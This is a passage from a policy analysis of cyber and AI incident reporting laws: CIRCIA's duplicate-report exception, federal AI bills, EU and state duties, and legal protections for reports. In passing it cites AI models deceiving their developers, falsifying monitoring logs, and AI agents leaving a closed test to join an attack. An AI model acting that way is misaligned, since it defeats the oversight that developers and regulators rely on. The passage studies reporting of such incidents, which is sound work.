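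The developer would then send an update whenever it learned something significant, such as that there was a second victim. It would also have to submit a full report by a fixed deadline, perhaps 45 days after the first notice, with extensions for hard cases. The CIRCIA statute sets no such deadline, but a deadline seems more important for AI because a developer explaining its own model's failure has less reason than a cyberattack victim to complete its report.

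## Choosing who receives the report and making it count for other agencies

A developer that can write its first notice in half a page may still have to send it to several federal agencies. Congress faced a similar problem in 2022, because many of the companies it wanted CIRCIA to cover already reported cyberattacks to another agency. Congress left those duties in place but gave companies a way to avoid the extra report to CISA, though no company can use it yet.

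### When a report to another agency counts

Under the "substantially similar" exception in the U.S. Code, a company does not have to report to CISA if it meets all of these conditions:

- A law, regulation or contract already requires it to report the incident to another federal agency.
- The information it must give that agency is substantially similar to what CISA requires.
- It must report within a substantially similar time.
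- CISA has an agreement with the other agency and a working way to receive its reports.

A defense contractor that must report a cyber incident to the Pentagon within 72 hours faces the same deadline under CIRCIA. The exemption from filing a second report starts only "once an agency agreement and sharing mechanism is in place". Until CISA and the Pentagon have both, the contractor will have to report twice, even if the two forms contain identical questions.

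JD Supra's *CISA Posts Notice of Proposed Rulemaking Under CIRCIA* explains that even with an agreement in place, a company must still check whether the specific report it owes is similar enough in content and timing. CISA does not intend to define "substantially similar information" in the final rule, and would instead look at whether the questions on the two forms are functionally equivalent. A company would have to make that comparison during the attack, before the 72-hour deadline.

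Updates need to meet the same conditions. If the other agency requires one report and no updates, the company can skip its first report to CISA but must still send CISA any supplemental reports.

Under each agreement, the other agency must pass reports to CISA soon enough to meet CIRCIA's own deadlines. If a contractor reports to the Pentagon at hour 71 of the 72 allowed, the Pentagon has one hour to pass the report on, which probably requires an automated system.

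CISA does not appear to have announced any agreements by mid-November 2026, though some may exist in draft. Federal News Network's *CISA revives push toward long-awaited cyber incident reporting rules* (2026) reported in June that officials had promised agreements but given few details about their progress. CISA's *CIRCIA Draft Regulations* (2024) would recognize an agreement only if it is publicly posted and has not expired, and Jenner & Block expects CISA to keep a catalog of agreements on its website once it issues the final rule. A company should assume it has to report to CISA until its regulator appears in that catalog.

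### What agencies must pass to each other

CIRCIA also requires federal agencies to share the cyber incident reports they receive with CISA, whether or not the exception applies. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, an agency must do this as soon as possible and within 24 hours of receiving a report, unless an agreement sets a shorter time. This duty also applies to independent regulators and overrides other laws that would prevent the sharing. CISA must follow any stricter confidentiality rules that bind the sending agency.

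This duty begins when the final rule takes effect, so agencies don't yet have to comply. From then on, CISA will also have to share the reports it receives with the agencies that the President, or someone the President designates, selects.

Sharing between agencies does not by itself exempt a company from reporting to each of them. Without an agreement, the Pentagon would forward the contractor's report to CISA within a day, and the contractor would still have to send CISA its own. CISA would receive two accounts of one attack, possibly written by different people at different times, and its analysts would have to recognize that both describe the same event.

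Agencies were still forwarding reports by hand in 2024. According to GAO's *Federal Cybersecurity Incident Reporting*, DHS was updating its technology and hiring staff to review, analyze and share reports. Forwarding by hand may be fast enough to inform CISA within 24 hours, but probably not to meet the exception's tighter timing.

### Why companies doubt the exception will help

Fein and colleagues point out that CISA's proposed rule did not identify any existing duty that would qualify for the exception. At the June 2026 town halls, speakers from several sectors asked CISA to use the exception to align CIRCIA with HIPAA, the SEC's disclosure rules, and other federal and state requirements. CISA promised to coordinate with other agencies to avoid an undue burden, but it did not commit to changing its approach to "substantially similar". Fein and colleagues took this to mean that harmonization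 could be limited.

CISA could not have granted most of those requests anyway. HIPAA's 60-day limit is far too long to count as similar, and the SEC's deadline starts from a different event. State laws can't qualify because the exception covers only reports to federal agencies. Congress or the other regulators would have to change these duties to align them with CIRCIA.

Credit unions look like a more promising case, since their federal regulator, the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), also requires reports within 72 hours. But NAFCU, a trade association for credit unions, objected in its *Regulatory Comment CISA Cyber Incident Reporting* that CISA wants more forensic detail and more follow-up than the NCUA does. It feared this would make the exception hard to use.

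Each agency's position is defensible. CISA needs to know how attackers got in so that it can link related attacks, while a financial regulator may mainly need to know that a credit union can't serve its members. Healey (2026) argues in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* that policymakers need a framework tying reports to policy purposes before they can harmonize them. The NCUA example supports this argument, because the deadlines already match and the remaining disagreement is about what the reports are for.

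CISA has some room to compromise. In February 2026 it asked the public how it could interpret "substantially similar" to accept other agencies' reports in place of its own, according to the law firm Wiley. CIRCIA lets CISA contact a company whose report arrived through another agency, so CISA could accept a shorter first report from the NCUA and ask the credit union for the technical details later. That would require a looser test than comparing the two forms question by question.

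Congress seems to have expected more. Discussing the many existing reporting rules, Representative Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, said "we wanted this to be the one", Federal News Network reported. In March 2026, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said the administration wanted rules that made sense for industry and still gave the government useful threat intelligence (Chavez, 2026, *Trump Administration Signals Potential Revisions To Federal Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*). By September, Cairncross was saying that CIRCIA would harmonize incident reporting, Federal News Network reported.

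The final rule can only partly reduce duplicate reporting. CISA can copy questions from other agencies' forms, but it can't excuse a company from reporting unless it has signed an agreement with the other agency. The catalog of these agreements will be a better test of Cairncross's claim than the rule. If it lists the Pentagon and the main financial regulators on the day the rule takes effect, many companies will be able to file one report. If it is empty, CIRCIA will have added another reporting requirement to the 45 that the Cyber Incident Reporting Council counted in 2023.

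### One duty, one portal, one form or shared reports

People who call for a single reporting channel can mean quite different things:

- One legal duty gives a company a single definition, deadline and recipient.
- One portal lets a company file everything on the same website, though each law keeps its own definition and deadline.
- One common form asks the same questions for every agency, but the company still has to send each agency a copy on time.
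- Sharing behind the scenes leaves the company to file separately with each agency, while officials exchange what they receive.

Only a single legal duty to report removes most of the work of deciding which laws apply and when each deadline started. A portal or common form mainly saves a company from typing the same information more than once. Sharing reports between agencies gives officials a fuller picture but doesn't reduce the company's work.

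CIRCIA combines these designs. CISA has a portal and drew on the Council's model form, and agencies must share reports. Under the exception, a company would still have two legal duties but could satisfy both with one report.

Under the statute, a regulator could also take the simpler route of telling companies that a report to CISA satisfies its own rule. But companies would then lose some protection, because under the U.S. Code, CIRCIA's limit on using a company's report to regulate it does not apply if the regulator has expressly allowed companies to meet its requirements by reporting to CISA. The proposal for a single report to CISA in the SC Media opinion article would avoid this loss, because the original protections would follow the report to every agency.

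In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point for reporting cyber and data incidents, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would run it. A company could use it to file reports under several laws, including NIS2 (for essential services), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and DORA (for financial firms), and the system would send each report to the right authorities.

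Most of the underlying duties would stay separate. The Commission did propose extending the GDPR's reporting deadline from 72 to 96 hours and requiring reports to authorities only for breaches likely to pose a high risk to people. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents member governments, must agree on the proposal before it becomes law, and they appear not to have done so yet.

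The European portal would handle different deadlines better than CIRCIA's exception can. A hospital could report an attack on day 3 and add details of stolen patient records weeks later without having to show that the two laws are similar. The hospital would still need to know which laws applied.

Any portal that collects detailed reports also becomes a target. Speakers at CISA's town halls worried about the agency storing descriptions of many companies' systems, defenses and unpatched vulnerabilities in one place. An AI portal could hold material just as useful to attackers, such as a description of how someone got past the security around a model's weights. This is a good reason to keep the first notice short and move sensitive details to a more secure system.

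### Reporting stolen model weights

The theft of model weights would create duties under both cybersecurity and AI law. Suppose CIRCIA's rule is in force as proposed and covers an AI developer. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, the developer's security staff conclude that an intruder has copied the weights of a frontier model. A week later, investigators discover that the intruder got in through a flaw in remote-access software.

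For CISA, the theft is a cyber incident that caused a substantial loss of confidentiality. It would also be reportable to the Commerce Department under either of two U.S. House bills, the FRONTIER Act or Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act. The table shows what CIRCIA and each bill would require of the developer.

| | CIRCIA as proposed | FRONTIER Act | Moran's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
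| Recipient | CISA | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| First report due | Thursday, 9 a.m. | Thursday, 9 a.m. | The following Monday, or sooner if serious harm is imminent or continuing |
| Main contents | Affected systems, flaws exploited, defenses in place, attackers' methods | Date, why the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model | Detailed description, suspected attackers, how they got in, which safeguards failed |
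| After investigators find the software flaw | Must send an update | May amend its report | Must send an update |

The developer would therefore have to make at least three filings under CIRCIA and the FRONTIER Act, or four under CIRCIA and Moran's bill.

Neither bill contains an exception like CIRCIA's. The FRONTIER Act does not mention CISA, even though it lets state attorneys general opt in to receive reports. Moran's bill directs the Secretary to minimize duplication and allows sharing with other agencies, but it still requires a report to the Secretary. It also lets the Secretary coordinate with other agencies to receive reports, so Commerce might be able to let developers file through CISA's portal.

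CIRCIA's exception could excuse the developer from reporting to CISA if its report to Commerce was similar enough. As written, each bill would probably fail a different condition. The FRONTIER Act has the right deadline but requires too little information. The Under Secretary could add questions by regulation, but the developer would still owe CISA its updates, because the bill doesn't clearly require any. Moran's bill requires updates and information closer to what CISA wants, but its seven-day deadline is too long, though the Secretary could shorten it.

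CISA and Commerce would also need an agreement. If they took as long to reach one as CISA has taken with other agencies, developers could spend years reporting every theft of model weights twice.

Officials would at least share some of what they received. Stealing weights is a cyber incident, so CIRCIA would require Commerce to forward a report of the theft to CISA within 24 hours. CISA could have both accounts by Friday morning. But Commerce would be certain to receive CISA's more detailed account only if the President or a designee had named Commerce as an appropriate recipient. Reports about a model deceiving its developer might never reach CISA, since it is doubtful that such behavior is a cyber incident.

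Congress could avoid the double filing by writing into the AI law that a report to Commerce also satisfies CIRCIA from the day the AI duty begins, without requiring an agreement between the agencies. For thefts and break-ins, Commerce's form would include the technical questions that CISA asks. Under CIRCIA's exception, companies must file twice until the agencies reach an agreement, whereas under this alternative the agencies would bear the consequences of their delay.

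Commerce might fail to forward a report, leaving CISA unaware of a serious theft. That would be a strong objection if thousands of companies were reporting, but with a few dozen developers, an official at Commerce could telephone CISA about each theft until the two agencies had a better system.

### Commerce, its AI center or CISA

Who should receive the reports depends partly on what most of them will be about. CISA's staff know how intruders break into networks and how to warn other potential victims, which officials would need after a theft of model weights. The staff of CAISI, Commerce's AI testing center, are better placed to assess reports of strange model behavior and ask useful questions. The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary's office that could also receive reports, but it would probably have to borrow CAISI's experts at first.

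Responding to the Hugging Face breach required both kinds of knowledge. Hugging Face had to find out what the intruder had reached and remove it, which is familiar work for CISA. Someone also had to work out why hundreds of AI agents had left a closed test and joined an attack, and CISA has much less experience with that.

Each possible recipient also has other work that could conflict with receiving reports. CAISI has relied on developers voluntarily letting it test their models. If the people running those tests also received reports that could lead to penalties, developers might become less willing to cooperate. CISA faces a similar tension, since companies that used to deal with it voluntarily will be required to, and it can subpoena them.

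The conflict at Commerce could be sharper. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and the Under Secretary would license the organizations that assess the largest developers. Sending reports to the department that holds these powers would help in an emergency, because officials could act within hours. But a developer that knows its first report might lead to a suspension has a reason to make the incident sound minor. Commerce also promotes American business, and critics could reasonably ask whether it would be eager to draw attention to a leading company's failure.

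Separating the staff who receive reports from those who investigate violations would reduce the conflict but not remove it, because the staff who receive reports would still have to tell the Secretary about an imminent danger.

Access to classified information matters most when a foreign government may be responsible for an incident. Intelligence agencies might already know who took a model's weights, or be watching the same attackers elsewhere. CISA regularly handles classified information, and CIRCIA requires it to consult the Director of National Intelligence on monthly briefings to Congress, which can include classified material.

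CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which mostly does open scientific work, although CAISI has worked with national security agencies on testing. Commerce has staff who handle classified material for export controls, but a new reporting office would need its own cleared staff and secure systems. Moran's bill would require procedures to protect classified information and expressly allow the Secretary to share reports with intelligence agencies. The FRONTIER Act's reporting section has neither provision. Some of the developer's employees would also need clearances. Otherwise, officials might know who the thieves were but be unable to tell the engineers trying to stop them.

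Commerce seems the better recipient for a law that covers loss of control and deception as well as theft, provided that CAISI's experts read the reports and CISA immediately gets the ones about intrusions. If Congress required reports only about stolen weights, sending them to CISA would make more sense and would avoid creating a new office.

### Reports to the European Union

A single American channel would not satisfy the EU AI Act's duty to report to the European Commission's AI Office. Congress can let one report satisfy two American laws, but it cannot change what EU law requires. CIRCIA's exception is similarly limited, covering only reports to other federal agencies.

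In the stolen-weights example, a developer that had signed the EU's code of practice would have five days to report the theft as a serious cybersecurity breach. If it learned of the breach at 9 a.m. on Monday, its report would be due on Saturday. Even if the developer were American, the EU's AI Office could therefore hear about the theft two days before the Commerce Department would under Moran's bill.

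The EU would have to agree to accept an American report for it to count in Europe, and might need to amend the AI Act first. The two governments would also have to settle how quickly Commerce would forward reports and who could read them. American officials might refuse to send details of a theft that intelligence agencies were still investigating. European officials might not want to depend on a foreign government to warn them of dangers to their own citizens.

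Agreeing on a common form would be easier. Commerce and the AI Office could ask the same basic questions, so a developer could send both the same document. The EU's proposed entry point would not help, because the Commission did not include AI Act reports in it. But for a few dozen developers with rare incidents, sending one document to two governments would be a small burden.

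## Deciding what happens to state reporting duties

Congress can decide what happens to the reporting duties in California, New York and Illinois, though it can't change what European law requires of an AI developer. It could leave the state duties in place, rely on the states to accept a federal report instead, or override them. Lawmakers had a similar choice when they wrote CIRCIA, because every state already had a data breach law.

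### What CIRCIA did about state breach laws

CIRCIA appears to have left state reporting laws alone, since its efforts to harmonize reporting all concern federal agencies. The Cyber Incident Reporting Council coordinates only federal duties, and the exception from reporting to CISA covers only reports to other federal agencies, as National Law Review notes. When DHS asked Congress for help with harmonization in 2023, it didn't ask for power to override the states.

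The hospital company in the earlier example would therefore still have to notify the Texas attorney general and the affected Texans after reporting to CISA. CIRCIA would add a federal report to the state ones.

This makes CIRCIA a poor precedent for displacing state AI laws. Supporters of displacement could still cite it as a warning, arguing that Congress left too many reporting duties in place in 2022. But most of the trouble since then has been among federal agencies, and overriding state law would not have fixed it.

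A better argument for treating AI differently is that its state and federal reports would overlap more. State breach laws mainly make companies notify the people whose records were stolen, which CISA has no interest in doing. The state AI laws and the federal AI bills direct the same few developers to report the same kinds of danger to officials. If a federal office handled those reports well, a second report to a state would add less than a breach letter adds to a CISA report.

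### Keeping both duties

If Congress created a federal reporting duty without mentioning the states, developers would have to meet both federal and state duties. A developer whose model had deceived it in a dangerous way would report to the Commerce Department and to four state offices. With so few developers and incidents, the extra paperwork would be small.

Federal officials might be able to see some of the reports without a new law. California's attorney general or its Office of Emergency Services may pass incident reports to the federal government, according to the text that Counsel Stack reproduces. They must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security or the developer's cybersecurity. They can also refuse, so this option doesn't replace a federal reporting duty.

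More state offices could start receiving incident reports. In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed HB 286, which would have required incident reports to be sent to the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within 15 days. *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reported that the White House told a state senate leader in February 2026 that it considered the bill "unfixable", and that the bill later died in the Utah Senate. Fiefia has since won a seat in that chamber. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported that he plans to reintroduce the bill in the coming session.

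### Letting a federal report satisfy the state

California has already written a way for a federal report to replace its own. Its Office of Emergency Services may adopt a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document, provided that the document meets two conditions:

- Its standards for reporting critical safety incidents are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's.
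- Its purpose is to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.

The federal document doesn't have to require any report to California.

A developer that wants to rely on a designated document must first declare its intent to the Office. California then treats the developer as complying with the state's reporting duty to the extent that it meets the federal standard. If it misses a federal deadline, it also violates California law. The developer can withdraw its declaration and go back to reporting to the state. The Office must revoke the designation if the federal document no longer meets the conditions.

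Because a guidance document can qualify, California could enforce voluntary federal guidance against any developer that chose to rely on it. Federal officials could therefore offer developers a single reporting standard in California before Congress acts.

The Office has probably not designated anything yet, because Congress has passed no AI incident reporting law. CIRCIA's rule would be a poor candidate for designation even once in force, because it covers cyberattacks and would miss most cases of a model deceiving its developer.

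The FRONTIER Act would probably qualify as equivalent, since it has a shorter deadline than California's law and covers more incidents. The same is true of Representative Moran's bill, but California might have to wait for the Secretary of Commerce to decide which developers the bill covers before calling the federal duty equivalent.

California's arrangement avoids two problems with CIRCIA's "substantially similar" exception. The state decides once, in advance, whether the federal standard is good enough, so a company doesn't have to compare two forms during an emergency. The arrangement also doesn't require an agreement with a federal agency. The weakness is that the Office "may" designate a federal standard but doesn't have to, and developers would have to keep reporting to California until it did.

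California would also lose direct access to some incident reports. It could punish a developer for filing a federal report late even if no state official had seen the report. The state's annual summary covers only incidents that the Office has reviewed, so it would omit those reported only to the federal government. The Office would be wise to ask Commerce for copies of the reports before designating a federal standard.

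New York has a similar provision. Illinois does too, but its provision also requires the federal standard to mandate outside audits, as the FRONTIER Act does for large developers. One federal law could therefore end most of the duplication without overriding any state's law, if officials in all three states were willing to accept it.

### Overriding the state duties

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would bar state and local governments from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting.

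California might argue that the word "new" doesn't cover its duty, which has been in force since January 2026. The summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan shows that the sponsors meant to displace that duty. Congress could avoid a lawsuit over this by naming the three state laws in the bill.

More seriously, section 9 stops states from requiring reports that the bill itself doesn't require. The federal duty covers only four kinds of incident, and only models above the computing threshold, but the bar on state duties covers safety or security incidents involving "an AI model" of any size, including a "material failure of a safety mitigation". It also covers "other events" that bear on a model's potential to cause catastrophic harm.

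Suppose thieves copy the weights of a model trained with half the computing power of the federal threshold. The developer would not have to file a federal report, and no state could pass a law aimed at AI developers to require one. The same would be true of many near misses, such as the weights left exposed online for nine days in the earlier example. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could widen this gap by raising the threshold, which would end the federal duty for some models without restoring the states' power to require reports.

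Section 9 exempts laws of general application that don't target AI developers, so an AI company that lost its customers' personal data would still have to comply with state breach laws. The result is the same under the FRONTIER Act and CIRCIA.

The June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would instead have overridden, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, while leaving states free to regulate how people use AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. Trahan's office described the three states' frontier safety laws as "federalized", but Roll Call noted that the draft doesn't distinguish this from preemption. The draft would have given developers 15 days to report an incident and 24 hours to report an imminent risk, the same deadlines as in California.

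According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft's federal transparency and audit duties would have expired with the freeze on state laws unless Congress renewed them. CAISI's authority to receive incident reports would have ended at the same time, but states would at least have regained their power. The July text of the FRONTIER Act sets no expiry date for either the federal duties or the limits on state laws.

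On 19 November, Trahan proposed softening section 9. In her new summary, she calls for "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one and override weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Ten days later, the full text had still not been released, and Broadband Breakfast listed who would decide which laws are "more protective" among the matters to watch.

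For incident reporting, a floor might change less than its supporters expect. The current state duties mostly look weaker than those in the July text, because all three states define an incident more narrowly and California allows more time. A floor would probably displace them until legislators strengthened them. The main difference is that a floor would let states add requirements that the July text would forbid, such as reports of near misses.

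Some state laws would be hard to classify as more or less protective than the federal law. A state might require a report within 24 hours but cover fewer kinds of incident. A developer could reasonably read such a law either way, and might have to report to both governments until a court decided.

The sponsors will probably have to start again in January, when the next Congress convenes and unfinished bills lapse. In September, Representative Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a possible floor vote on a combined package in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats then won majorities in both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Their win probably makes a federal minimum that states can exceed more likely than the July version of section 9, though neither party is united on preemption.

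### What state attorneys general would receive

The FRONTIER Act would displace state laws but give the states a role in return. A state attorney general could opt in to receive the incident reports that developers send to the Under Secretary, along with large developers' regular summaries of the risks from using their own models. Those who opted in could also sue a developer that failed to report, seeking a civil penalty and a court order to comply.

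The federal government would have priority in these cases. A state attorney general would have to send the U.S. Attorney General and the Under Secretary a copy of the complaint before filing it, or at the same time if earlier notice wasn't feasible. The U.S. Attorney General could join the case. If the Justice Department had already sued the developer over the same violation, the state couldn't sue while that case was pending. If the Justice Department sued second, the state's case would pause and would resume only if the federal case were dismissed without a decision on the merits.

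This gives a state a useful remedy when federal officials ignore a violation, but if they bring a weak case, the state can't bring a stronger one alongside it.

The opt-in also depends on the Under Secretary, who "may" write the regulations under which attorneys general would opt in, but would have no deadline for doing so. If the Under Secretary never wrote them, the states might have no way to receive reports, and so no power to sue. Congress could fix this by changing "may" to "shall" and setting a deadline.

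The bill also sets no deadline for the Under Secretary to pass a report on, whereas CIRCIA sets one for federal agencies. A state attorney general could receive a report weeks after the incident, which would be soon enough for a lawsuit but too late to serve as a warning.

The reports would also go only to attorneys general. California's Office of Emergency Services and New York's new office, which those states chose to handle AI incidents, would not receive them directly. If an AI agent were attacking hospitals in California, the emergency office would need to know more urgently than the attorney general would. The bill doesn't specify whether the attorney general could share the report with that office.

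### Could the state duties end before the federal one begins?

The FRONTIER Act could end state reporting duties before the ordinary federal duty begins. Its bar on state duties has no start date, so it would normally take effect as soon as the president signed the bill. The federal duty depends on a mechanism that the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up.

| Provision of the July text | When it would start |
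|---|---|
| Bar on state incident reporting duties | On enactment |
| 24-hour report to law enforcement of an imminent risk of death or serious injury | On enactment |
| 72-hour report to the Under Secretary | In practice, when the mechanism opens, which is due within 180 days |
| State attorneys general's access to reports | After regulations that the Under Secretary may write, with no deadline |

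If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the mechanism would be due by 28 August. Until it opened, most incidents would go unreported unless developers chose to report them. The bill's design would create this gap even if everyone met their deadlines.

A delay in setting up the federal mechanism would prolong any gap in reporting duties. MeriTalk reported in November 2026 that CIRCIA's rule was still unpublished, more than four and a half years after President Biden signed the law. If CIRCIA had overridden state breach laws immediately, many companies could have spent those years without a legal duty to tell customers about stolen data.

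To see what a two-year delay would do to AI reporting, suppose a federal law passes on 1 March 2027 but the federal mechanism doesn't open until 1 March 2029. On 1 June 2027, a developer's staff establish that a model has been falsifying its monitoring logs, as in the earlier example that all three state laws would cover. Nobody's life is in imminent danger.

| Arrangement | Who must receive a report in June 2027 | What happens from March 2029 |
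|---|---|---|
| State and federal duties coexist | New York and Illinois by 4 June, California by 16 June | Developers report to the states and Commerce |
| States accept a federal report | The same, if the states wait until the federal mechanism works | Developers can report to Commerce alone |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Nobody | Developers report to Commerce |
| Floor preemption, if it starts on enactment | Probably nobody, because the state duties look weaker on paper | Developers report to Commerce and to any state with a stricter duty |
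| Great American AI Act draft, if preemption starts on enactment | Nobody | Developers report to CAISI for one year, until its authority ends |

A floor does not close the gap by itself, because a comparison of the two laws' wording would favor the federal duty even while nobody could comply with it. Whether the gap closes depends on when the floor takes effect, which Trahan's unreleased text may or may not address.

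Under the second arrangement, California should designate the federal law only once the federal reporting mechanism is working. If it did so earlier, a developer could declare that it was relying on federal law and then report to nobody.

Two years may be too pessimistic for the FRONTIER Act, because the statute itself settles most of what CISA has had to decide by regulation. The Under Secretary would mainly need a secure form and people to read the reports. But CISA already existed in 2022 and was taking voluntary reports, whereas the Secretary of Commerce would first have to appoint the Under Secretary and build a new office.

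One sentence added to the bill could remove the risk by keeping state reporting duties in force until the Under Secretary's mechanism was open and developers were legally required to use it. Supporters of a national standard would lose very little, since the state duties would last only 180 days longer if the office opened on time. If it opened late, the states would still be receiving reports.

### One national duty or several

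Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, wants a consistent standard for companies in all 50 states. At a panel on 1 December 2026, he warned that states might define AI products differently and that inconsistent rules would burden smaller businesses most, Keith reported. "Preemption for its own sake is not really an objective," he said.

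His concern about definitions applies to incident reporting, because the three states share a definition but are not obliged to keep it. His concern about small businesses applies much less, since few of them train models above the federal threshold. CCIA has also estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly from extra tax revenue as companies adopt AI faster. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The figure also covers state AI laws of every kind, so it is almost no help in estimating the cost of a one-page incident report.

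The stronger case for a national duty is still that federal officials can do more with the reports than state offices can. Trahan's office argued in June that frontier safety standards "belong and can be better implemented at the federal level". Even Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, told the panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Most of the incidents these laws cover involve those risks. However, Fiefia's own Utah proposal would have required developers to report to the state.

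Opponents of preemption doubt that Congress will keep up. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said state lawmakers had been a "backstop" while Congress stalled. He objected that the June draft would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. That month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the draft's three-year freeze, warning that the technology industry would use it in court to strike down state measures, according to Broadband Breakfast. Fiefia, one of the signers, told the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Keith presents this as a criticism of the FRONTIER Act, but the three-year limit comes from the June draft, and the July text would bind the states for longer.

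Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, doesn't object to a common standard, but he wants Congress to identify the strongest state protections and match them. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argued similarly in June that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

The FRONTIER Act's reporting provisions meet part of Steinhauser's test, because they cover more incidents than the state laws and set a deadline at least as short. They fail it on near misses and smaller models, where the bill would stop states from requiring reports without replacing those requirements. Congress could correct this by barring state reporting duties only for events that developers must report to the Under Secretary.

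That limit and a later start date would resolve much of the disagreement over reporting. Developers would have one duty for the most serious incidents, and states could experiment with rules for the rest. Schruers could fairly object that companies would still have to watch 50 legislatures for new requirements. But only three have so far passed a reporting duty for frontier developers.

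## Protecting reports and enforcing the duty

Before an AI developer reports an incident, its lawyers will want to know who could see the report, who could use it against the company, and what would happen if the company didn't report. Congress addressed these questions for cyberattacks in CIRCIA. Companies that report get strong legal protection, but they can lose much of it if they wait until CISA forces them to respond.

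### What CIRCIA protects

The U.S. Code gives a company that reports to CISA several protections:

- Nobody can get the report through the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) or a state public records law.
- A company that includes trade secrets or its lawyers' confidential advice doesn't lose the right to keep them from other people.
- Nobody can sue the company for submitting the report.
- Nobody can use the report as evidence or demand a copy in a lawsuit. The same applies to drafts and other records that the company created solely to prepare it.
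- Governments can't regulate the company using information they obtained solely from the report, with the limited exceptions described earlier.

Voluntary reports get similar treatment. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *CISA Proposes Sweeping Cyber Incident Reporting for U.S. Companies* notes that the proposed rule would also protect a company's answers to CISA's follow-up questions.

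These rules protect the report but not the facts behind it. Suppose a hospital's technology director wrote an email postponing a security update, and attackers then got in through the flaw the update would have fixed. Patients who sued the hospital could still demand the email, because the director didn't write it for CISA. A regulator that heard about the attack from patients could also investigate.

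The reports CISA receives can also inform general cybersecurity rules. If 40 hospitals reported attacks through the same flaw, a regulator with the right authority could require every hospital to fix it, but couldn't fine one of the 40 based on that hospital's report.

Federal officials can use reports to find threats and vulnerabilities, prevent specific threats of death or serious injury, and investigate the attackers. But the ban on using a report as evidence applies to any trial, not just one against the company that filed it. Read literally, it would stop prosecutors from showing the hospital's report to a jury even at the attacker's trial. They would have to rely on the hospital's computer logs and other records instead.

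### From a request to a court order

If a company doesn't report, CISA can take these steps under the U.S. Code:

1. CISA may ask a company for information if it has reason to believe, from news coverage or anything else the government knows, that the company failed to report. An answer gets the same protection as a report.
2. If the company hasn't given an adequate answer after 72 hours, CISA's director may issue a subpoena. The director can't delegate this decision.
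3. If the company doesn't comply with the subpoena, the director may refer the matter to the Attorney General, who can sue in federal court. The court can punish the company for contempt.

CIRCIA sets no fine for failing to report. The main threat to a company that doesn't report is that CISA may give information it obtains by subpoena to the Attorney General or a federal regulator, who may use it to prosecute the company or take enforcement action. A hospital that answers CISA's first request keeps the protection given to reports, but if it waits for the subpoena, CISA could pass the same facts to a prosecutor.

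CISA's draft rule also provides for referring a company to the officials who manage its federal contracts. A defense contractor could find that more worrying than a lawsuit over a subpoena.

The statute requires CISA to consider how hard it was to determine whether a reportable incident had occurred, and whether the company knew the reporting procedures. CISA must also publish the number of requests and subpoenas it issues each year. It hasn't issued any yet because the final rule isn't in force.

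The process also depends on CISA suspecting that an incident happened. That would be a greater weakness in an AI law, since people outside a developer may never hear of an incident on the developer's own computers.

### How the AI laws and bills differ

Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, borrows most of CIRCIA's protections. It would exempt reports from federal and state public records laws and preserve legal privileges. Nobody could use a report, or material created solely to prepare it, in a civil, criminal or administrative case against the developer that filed it. Governments couldn't use the information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it.

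The bill has three exceptions. Agencies could use the information to respond to or prevent a risk to national security or public safety. The Secretary of Commerce could use it to enforce the reporting duty. A developer would remain liable for the underlying conduct if someone could prove the case with information obtained independently of the report.

Moran's limit on using reports as evidence is narrower than CIRCIA's because it covers only cases against the developer. Prosecutors could apparently use a developer's report in a trial of the people who stole its model weights.

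The bill is also much tougher on developers that don't report. The Secretary could inspect a developer's records, issue subpoenas and investigate without first sending a request and waiting 72 hours. After a hearing, the Secretary could fine the developer up to $2 million, and each day of a continuing violation would count as a separate offense. The Secretary would have to consider how serious the violation was and whether the developer had tried in good faith to comply.

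However, Moran's bill doesn't clearly copy CIRCIA's rule that a company can lose protection by waiting for a subpoena. Congress should fix this, because a developer that hid an incident could argue that the records it eventually handed over were "information submitted under this section" and so had the same protection as an honest report.

The FRONTIER Act, another bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, takes nearly the opposite approach. Developers could report confidentially, and only officials with a specific need to know would have access to the reports. But the bill wouldn't stop anyone from using a report in a lawsuit or an enforcement action, and it wouldn't preserve privilege. Its FOIA exemption covers the outside assessments of the largest developers, not incident reports. To withhold an incident report from a journalist who requested it, the government would have to rely on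 FOIA's general exemptions, such as the one for confidential business information.

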